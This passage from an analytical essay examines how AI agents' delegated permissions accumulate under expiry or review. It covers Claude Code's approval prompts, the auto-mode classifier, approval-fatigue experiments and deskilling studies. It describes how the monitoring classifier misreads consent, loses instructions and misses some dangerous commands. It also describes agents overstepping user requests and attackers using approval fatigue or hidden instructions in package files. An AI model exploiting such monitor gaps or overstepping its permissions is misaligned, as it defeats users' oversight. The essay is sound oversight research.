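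For this reason, counting live permissions is a poor way to measure accumulated delegation when permissions end with the task. The owner would learn more by tracking the share of orders, replies and rejections that a person still decides.

When a permission ends with its task, the owner can reconsider before granting another, but probably won't write a new contract 160 times a day. Santos-Grueiro built eight templates that reproduced nearly all of the contract structures in a test, but didn't measure how long people take to write or review contracts. An owner who always uses the same template has in effect made a standing grant, much as a refresh token maintains access across a series of one-hour tokens.

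One of the events that Surapani and colleagues suggest, the addition of a tool, does respond to growth. They describe an agent that starts with permission to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments, and they say that adding a tool should lead to a new approval or narrower limits. If the firm had followed this rule, the owner would have had to review the calendar and email permissions before letting the assistant buy supplies. That would have been a form of bundled renewal, just as the total was about to increase. The rule wouldn't apply when an assistant went from five orders a month to fifty with the same purchasing permission.

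Tomašev and colleagues also suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would otherwise do, so that they keep the skills to judge its work. This modest measure reduces efficiency somewhat, but it limits how much work goes to the AI. The office manager could screen every fifth batch of job applications herself, so that she would still be able to take over the screening if the owner let the assistant's permission lapse.

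## Approval prompts in Claude Code, and what repeated asking does to attention

A permission that expires when a task ends covers every step of that task. The shortest grant covers a single action, so the agent must ask again before the next. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally worked mostly this way. In 2026, Anthropic handed most of these approvals to a second AI model after finding that people approved almost every request.

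### One command, one question

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt for running a program's tests, with the command and a short description. The user can answer yes, no, or "Yes, and don't ask again".

The last answer usually creates a standing grant, like "Always allow" in ChatGPT. For a command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in the same project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

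Many users chose to stop the permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands by June 2026. Most of these rules were extremely broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

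*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever the script contains. So some people responded to very short grants by making very long ones, and reading every prompt carefully wouldn't always have protected the others.

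### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released a preview of "auto mode" on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen another mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. It works roughly like this:

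1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, but ignores the very broad ones while auto mode is on.
2. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder go ahead without review.
3. A classifier, which is a second AI model, reviews nearly everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
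4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

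The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person clicking through prompts would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

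Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people rather than tracking each person over time. If those who reached 50 prompts tended to click fastest from the start, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

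Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already had the habit of clicking "yes". *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened the second time they saw it and kept falling after that. The testers also had little to lose, since a mistake wouldn't wreck their own project. Developers might be more careful at work, although they also have deadlines and distractions.

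Rarity is another possible reason, since Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command to find in a whole session. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who asked 30 students to spot malicious emails. The students did worse when 1% of the emails were malicious than when the share was higher.

People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. The requests were also in plain language and the session took minutes, so the frequency of bad requests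 is only one of several differences from Anthropic's test.

Yan's results also suggest that asking less often isn't enough to make people more careful. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and then saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18. But they chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

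Anthropic's experiment measured how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones it blocked, so a classifier that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well by blocking too much, since the version tested there wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, which is slightly worse than the later version's result on the planted commands.

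Anthropic also reports that, among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

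### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It takes the August figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

This approval rate, like other renewal rates, is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts and five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users rejected about 3%, six times as many as the dangerous commands alone would justify in this example. They presumably rejected many harmless commands they didn't want.

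*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct picture of routine renewal, from a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% that they approved by default, and 34% that they had become less careful over time. Of those surveyed, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Checking selectively is a sensible way to cope with hundreds of prompts, but the Anthropic test suggests that people are worse at it than they think.

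Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approvals either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear about more problems and get more prompts.

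Attackers can also exploit this "approval fatigue." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it. An attacker who controlled what an agent read could make it ask the user to approve dozens of harmless actions before a harmful one.

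Planting a bad request, as Anthropic did, is a much better test of attention than counting approvals. If the assistant at the café-equipment firm had to ask the office manager before each purchase, the owner could plant an order for forty identical coffee grinders once a month. The order would be set up so that it never reached the supplier. If the manager approved it, she probably hadn't put much thought into her earlier approvals.

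### Approving a plan and approving a step

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which it studies the project and proposes changes before making them. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem much more willing to reconsider when they see the whole job.

Some of that gap would exist even if people paid no more attention to plans, because a plan contains many things to disagree with. If a person had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, and the objections were independent, they would reject a ten-step plan 26% of the time and a sixteen-step plan 39% of the time. People also often choose plan mode because they want to discuss the approach.

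Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption. The option is labeled "No, keep planning", and the user can tell Claude what to change before it has written any code. A plain "No" to a command normally stops Claude in the middle of its work, though the user can add a comment that lets it continue. Many of the rejected plans were probably acceptable first drafts.

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems because people judged the same kinds of request with different amounts of context. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

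Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group of twenty saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
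| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from arranging it around the combined effect could be due to chance. Still, the overall drop from 55% to 24% is decent evidence that people decide better when they can see how a step fits into the whole, and it gives some support to bundled renewal.

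The fuller prompt took about twice as long. At 100 requests a day, a developer would spend roughly 55 minutes on approvals instead of 27, and would probably start skimming. People have time to examine the whole only if they do it much less often than they now approve individual steps.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. At the café-equipment firm, the owner might approve a plan to "remove old supplier records" without knowing that the assistant would count any supplier unused since spring as old. Approving a plan in Claude Code also grants much more than a "yes" to a single command, because the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which leaves most of the remaining decisions to the classifier.

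### An AI that approves another AI's actions

Auto mode removes most of the prompts by authorizing an AI classifier to answer them. By default, the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. This authorization is another standing grant, and an unusually important one, because it covers the check on everything else the agent does. Most users made this grant without taking any action, because a change of default turned auto mode on for them.

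The change is clearly an improvement for someone who had already switched the prompts off. It also suspends the broad rules that let any Python program run, which restores some checking that people had given up. A careful reviewer may be worse off. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such a person, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

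The classifier has trouble judging how far an earlier permission extends. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. It could also treat approval of one action as permission for similar actions later, creating a standing grant that nobody had chosen to give. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an approval given in conversation covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

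Restrictions can disappear by accident. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything, the classifier should enforce that instruction until the user lifts it. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so it may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A written rule against publishing avoids this problem.

When the classifier keeps blocking the agent, a person still has to decide, and will face some of the hardest decisions with less recent practice. But a prompt that appears once a week after several blocks is much more likely to get someone's attention than the eightieth prompt of the afternoon.

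The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the classifier allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries most about hidden instructions from attackers. For example, a software package's test instructions could tell the agent to download a second package that steals data, and each step could look like normal work to the classifier.

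Willison would prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. A sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, limits them this way without a person or an AI having to judge each command. Anthropic found that letting commands run freely inside one cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The protection depends on setting the boundary correctly, and some work has to cross it. The café-equipment firm's assistant could draft emails and compare prices in a sandbox, but it would have to leave to send an email or place an order.

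## Default expiry compared with periodic review

Most of the cases below used default expiry, and renewal required anything from a click to a vote in Congress. But employers usually review computer access periodically, and national emergencies have been subject to both expiry and review.

| Case | Who must act to renew | If nobody acts | What happened | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state agencies | Legislature, usually with the governor | Agency ends | Legislatures ended 7–21% of those they reviewed | Many reformed, some enlarged |
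| Section 702 | Congress and the president | Power ends, but existing approvals run their course | Six renewals from 2012, then a lapse in June 2026 | Tighter rules for searches, wider collection |
| National emergencies, yearly expiry | The president | Emergency ends | 44 renewed within a year, and only five of 91 ever lapsed | Number in force rose from 34 in 2019 to 48 in March 2026 |
| National emergencies, six-monthly review | Nobody | Emergency continues | Congress ended one | Same growth |
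| French AI video surveillance | Parliament | Permission ends | Lapsed for a year, then came back | Much wider |
| Subscriptions when a payment card changes | Customer | Subscription stops | Subscriber numbers fell by 8 points a month instead of 2 | None |
| Employees' computer access, periodic review | Usually nobody | Depends on the software's settings | Managers at one company kept 93.9% of permissions | Slightly narrower |
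| Claude Code's manual prompts | User | Action doesn't go ahead | Users approved 97% | About half of command-line users wrote lasting rules |

The percentages are hard to compare because the terms differ so much in length. Texas typically reviews an agency every twelve years and has abolished 7% of those it reviewed, or about 0.6% a year. The company in the table removed about 6% of its employees' permissions in a single review, and most companies hold one every year. Permissions therefore ended about ten times as fast under review as Texas agencies did under expiry. Closing an agency is much harder than deleting a permission, so the gap is weak evidence about which rule is better, but an expiry date is clearly less effective when the term is long.

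National emergencies are a fairer test because default expiry and periodic review both apply to the same powers. The yearly expiry has done somewhat better there. The Preamble notes that the drafters of the 1976 Act didn't expect each president to simply renew the existing emergencies.

Grants changed most when the people renewing them had to write new terms. When Congress renewed Section 702, it tightened the search rules, but France's Parliament used a renewal to extend AI surveillance to many more places. The terms stay the same when renewal takes only a short notice from a president or a click on "renew".

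### How the total grows under each rule

Suppose a company makes *a* new grants to AI systems each month. Each grant lasts *T* months, and the company renews a share *p* of those that fall due. If it has *N* grants in force, *N*/*T* of them fall due each month and a share 1 − *p* of those end. The total stops growing once as many grants end as begin:

*N*(1 − *p*)/*T* = *a*, so *N* = *aT*/(1 − *p*)

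The company then has *N*/*T* renewal decisions to make each month, which equals *a*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose instead that the company schedules a review of each grant every *T* months, holds each review with probability *r*, and ends a share *q* of the grants it reviews. A share *rq* of the grants ends every *T* months, so the total settles at *aT*/(*rq*). Expiry keeps the total lower only if 1 − *p* is greater than *rq*.

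As an illustration, take ten new grants a month and a term of twelve months:

| | Grants after 5 years | After 20 years | Eventually | Decisions a month, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever ends | 600 | 2,400 | No limit | None |
| Expiry, 97% renewed | 565 | 1,825 | 4,000 | 333 |
| Review held half the time, ending 5% | 571 | 1,907 | 4,800 | 200 |
| Expiry, 60% renewed | 277 | 300 | 300 | 25 |

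Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and accept about 60% of the tool's plans. Neither figure measures yearly renewals of AI permissions, so they only illustrate how much the renewal rate matters.

At a renewal rate of 97%, expiry dates have little effect in the first five years. The company would have 565 grants, compared with 600 if grants had no end dates, and it would take about 23 years to get halfway to the eventual 4,000. An organisation that adopted expiry dates in 2027 could easily conclude in 2032 that they were working, because nothing would have gone wrong and the total would still look manageable.

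A high renewal rate also creates a lot of work. At ten minutes each, 333 decisions take about 55 hours a month, while 25 take about four hours. People with 55 hours of renewals will probably approve them without reading them, which raises the renewal rate and creates more renewals.

The formula counts every ended grant as a success, whether or not anybody meant to end it. Suppose managers examine half of the expiring grants and end 5% of those, as they would under review. They approve the rest without looking, except that 2% of all the grants lapse because nobody saw the reminder. In total, 4.5% end each year, and the number in force settles at about 2,670, compared with 4,800 under review. Expiry's entire apparent advantage comes from missed reminders. Some of the lapsed grants deserved to end, but the Medicaid lapses show how easily people can lose something they need over a missed form.

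If expiry dates also led the company to make 15 grants a month instead of ten, a 97% renewal rate would give an eventual total of 6,000, which is worse than the 4,800 under the half-neglected review.

All these figures assume that the rates stay constant and that every grant is equally likely to end. But the number of new grants will probably rise as AI agents get more tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The renewal rate may also rise, as it seems to have for US state agencies once the first reviews cleared the backlog.

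Differences between grants matter even more. Suppose the company renews half of its grants 99% of the time and the other half only 21% of the time. The average for new grants is still 60%, but after 20 years the company has nearly 1,170 grants in force instead of 300. Almost all of them are the kind it renews 99% of the time, and those are likely to be the most important. A company could therefore end hundreds of minor grants a year while the important ones continued to accumulate.

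### When a lapse is a real option

The renewal rate depends partly on what happens if a grant lapses. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal model this problem in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and alone decides what to put to a vote. Voters can accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, they get a fallback set in advance by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing at all.

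The official proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the fallback, so the official can get more when the fallback is worse. If the fallback is close to what most voters want, the official can't ask for much more, but if it is no school, voters will approve a budget far above what they would have chosen.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge was worth building, a sensible planner would choose the same size whatever the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a replacement that every one of them thinks is too expensive.

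The café-equipment firm could face the same problem with its AI assistant. Suppose the owner would prefer the assistant to make 40 of the firm's 100 weekly decisions, and would pay $50 a week to take back each one beyond that. The supplier will renew the assistant's permissions only on its own terms.

| If the permissions lapse | Weekly loss, compared with the owner's ideal | Most decisions the owner will hand over |
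|---|---|---|
| Staff can do most of the work | $500 | 50 |
| Staff have forgotten how to do much of it | $2,000 | 80 |

In the second case, the owner agrees to hand over twice as many decisions as they think wise, because losing the assistant would be worse. The permissions have an end date and the owner reads the terms carefully, but neither helps much.

Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to the sunset bills then before Congress. They warned that the threat of ending a programme could strengthen the agency that ran it, especially if committees had too many reviews to do and found ending the programme unacceptable. For important programmes, they thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better.

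This follows the same logic as the theory that sunset laws strengthen a legislature against the governor, although the two seem to conflict. A bad fallback helps whoever writes the terms of renewal, whether that is the legislature or, in effect, the agency.

The firm's owner can keep control of the terms, so that the owner is able to narrow a permission as well as renew or refuse it. If the supplier offers only a complete package, the owner needs another supplier or staff who can do the work. The owner can also make permissions narrow when they expire rather than end entirely. When the permission to send emails expires, for example, the assistant could go back to drafting them. Customers would still get replies, and the owner could take a week to decide without much harm.

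A good fallback may not be enough if somebody else makes one proposal after another. Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a series of votes in which the proposer can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. Under fairly broad conditions, the proposer always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the initial fallback. The result depends on the voters wanting different things, so that a different majority can support each step. A single owner with settled preferences could stop agreeing. But three people at the firm made the original five grants, and a supplier that approached each of them separately might get further than if it approached them together.

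### Whether people can still do the work

Returning work to people is a realistic fallback only if they can still do it well. Some of the best evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

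Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% afterwards on days without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

Critics have suggested several other explanations. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but couldn't rule out other differences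 between the two groups.

The drop was also mostly in less dangerous growths. The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas per examination before and after, and slightly more cancers afterwards, though there were too few cancers to compare reliably.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, argue that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably handles one part. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. They propose regular practice without AI and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that rigorous trials should come next.

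A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three stages: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row below are comparable:

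| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues think the difference from the Polish results may be due to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any loss of skill might fade once doctors go back to working alone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the software, which may mean they never relied on it and so had little to lose when it was removed.

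Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unassisted detection at a Japanese hospital over three years. The doctors may have been improving for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study.

Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. The largest experiment analysed 585 of them. One group solved fraction problems with an AI chatbot available, and the other worked alone. After the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, the first group solved 71% of the remaining problems and the second solved 77%.

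The people who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The session took about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget fractions. A lack of practice or lower motivation seems a more likely explanation, especially as participants were paid the same whether they were right or wrong.

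The evidence for lasting skill loss is weak, and the better Norwegian trial is evidence against it. But those doctors still performed every examination themselves, with AI assisting. The office manager at the café-equipment firm may go years without reading a job application that the AI assistant rejected. None of these studies covers a comparable gap in practice, and the owner can only find out whether the manager can still screen applications by having her try.

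### Why renewing one grant at a time isn't enough

Even with a good fallback for each job, the firm could renew all five grants and end up delegating as much as before, because five separate end dates would have the owner decide on each job separately, as happened the first time. The owner would also have an added reason to renew, since the assistant has been doing each job without obvious trouble.

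Separate expiry dates can also make the fallback look more expensive than it is. Suppose a part-time clerk would cost the firm $20,000 a year and could take over purchasing, routine emails and screening applicants. The owner thinks having a person do any one of these jobs would be worth $8,000 a year. When the purchasing permission expires in March, $8,000 doesn't justify a $20,000 clerk, so the owner renews it. The same happens with emails in June and screening in October. Together, the three jobs would be worth $24,000, enough to justify hiring the clerk. An owner who planned ahead in March might see this, but a reminder about purchasing gives them no reason to think about applicants.

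Bundled renewal would let the owner weigh the three jobs together and notice harmful combinations, such as choosing suppliers while answering their complaints. For each permission, the list should include what the assistant did with it in the past year, why it was granted, and who would do the work if it ended. The owner should be able to renew some permissions, narrow others and let the rest lapse. If the only choice is to renew everything or nothing, the owner will renew every permission to keep the most indispensable one, just as legislators can pass a surveillance power because it is part of a defence bill. A "Renew all" button would be almost as bad, because it lets the owner approve 24 permissions with less thought than they would give to a single one.

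Nobody seems to have tested bundled renewal of AI permissions directly. The approval experiment that showed people an agent's earlier steps is encouraging, but the study of replaced payment cards suggests that giving permissions the same expiry date won't help unless they also appear in a single list.

### Four designs for the firm's assistant

Suppose that after a few more years the assistant has 24 permissions. It takes the owner ten minutes to examine one properly and an hour to think about the total. The owner could use any of these arrangements:

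| Design | Cost in a normal year | If the owner misses the reminder | When the owner considers the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate expiry dates | 4 hours, spread over 24 decisions | One job stops | Never |
| One common date with bundled renewal | 5 hours, in one sitting | All 24 jobs stop | Every year |
| Yearly review without expiry | 5 hours, or nothing if the owner skips it | Everything continues | Only when the owner holds the review |
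| Common date, after a trial without the AI | 5 hours, plus about 40 hours of extra staff work | All 24 jobs stop | Every year, with evidence about the fallback |

Separate expiry dates are the easiest to manage, because each decision is quick and a mistake affects only one job. But if the owner has a 3% chance of missing any given reminder, there is a 52% chance that at least one permission lapses by accident each year. The owner will restore it in a minute and may start to think of expiry dates as a nuisance. This design works well for removing permissions that nobody uses any more, such as the one left in place after the office manager's leave ended, but it does a poor job of limiting the rest.

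With a common date, the same 3% chance means an accidental lapse about once in 33 years. On average, the firm loses as many permissions by accident as it does with separate dates, but it loses all 24 at once. Idaho faced this problem on a much larger scale when its whole administrative code was about to expire. The firm could reduce the danger by having permissions lapse to narrower versions, so that the assistant could still draft emails and prepare orders for a person to approve.

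Reviewing every permission at once can also overload the reviewer. In a five-hour session, the last permissions on the list will get less attention than the first, so the riskiest should come first. A company with 4,000 permissions would need about 670 hours, which is four months of full-time work for one person. Such a company should review all of one AI system's permissions on the same date and stagger the dates across systems. This would spread the work while still letting a reviewer see everything one system can do. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute similarly recommends staggered waves of review for state agencies, to keep each round demanding.

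Review without expiry never cuts off work by accident, so it is the safest choice for something like an emergency account, where a wrongful lapse could be disastrous. Its weakness is that an owner can skip a review with no immediate consequence. An owner who skips every other review saves five hours in those years, but the permissions that most needed attention continue for another twelve months. An accountant, for example, could hold the owner to the date by refusing to finish the yearly accounts until the review is complete.

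The fourth design tests the fallback before the owner has to depend on it. For two weeks before the common date, the assistant stops buying supplies and answering routine emails, and people do both. If the assistant normally saves 20 hours a week on these jobs, the trial adds about 40 hours of work, some slower replies and probably a few mistakes. The owner finds out who can still do the work, how long it takes and what the assistant had been getting wrong. The staff also get the regular practice that van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors.

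A trial can also make the AI look better than it is. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it in the same three months. Comparing only the last two figures makes the software look helpful, although both are below the original rate. Similarly, if the firm compares the assistant with people who haven't ordered a part in three years, the trial will probably overstate the assistant's advantage. The owner should keep some records from before the assistant took over, and ignore the first few days of the trial while people get back into the job. The trial should also avoid the busiest weeks of the year, or the staff will look worse because they are overworked.

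Running a trial for all 24 permissions would take more time than most of them are worth. Some cover simple tasks, such as reading a calendar, that the office manager doesn't need to practice. For this firm, the best arrangement is probably one common date, with a trial each year for one or two of the jobs that would be hardest to take back. Applicant screening needs a different kind of trial, because the firm may have no vacancy during the usual two weeks. The owner could have the manager screen all the applications for the next job herself before looking at the assistant's ten.
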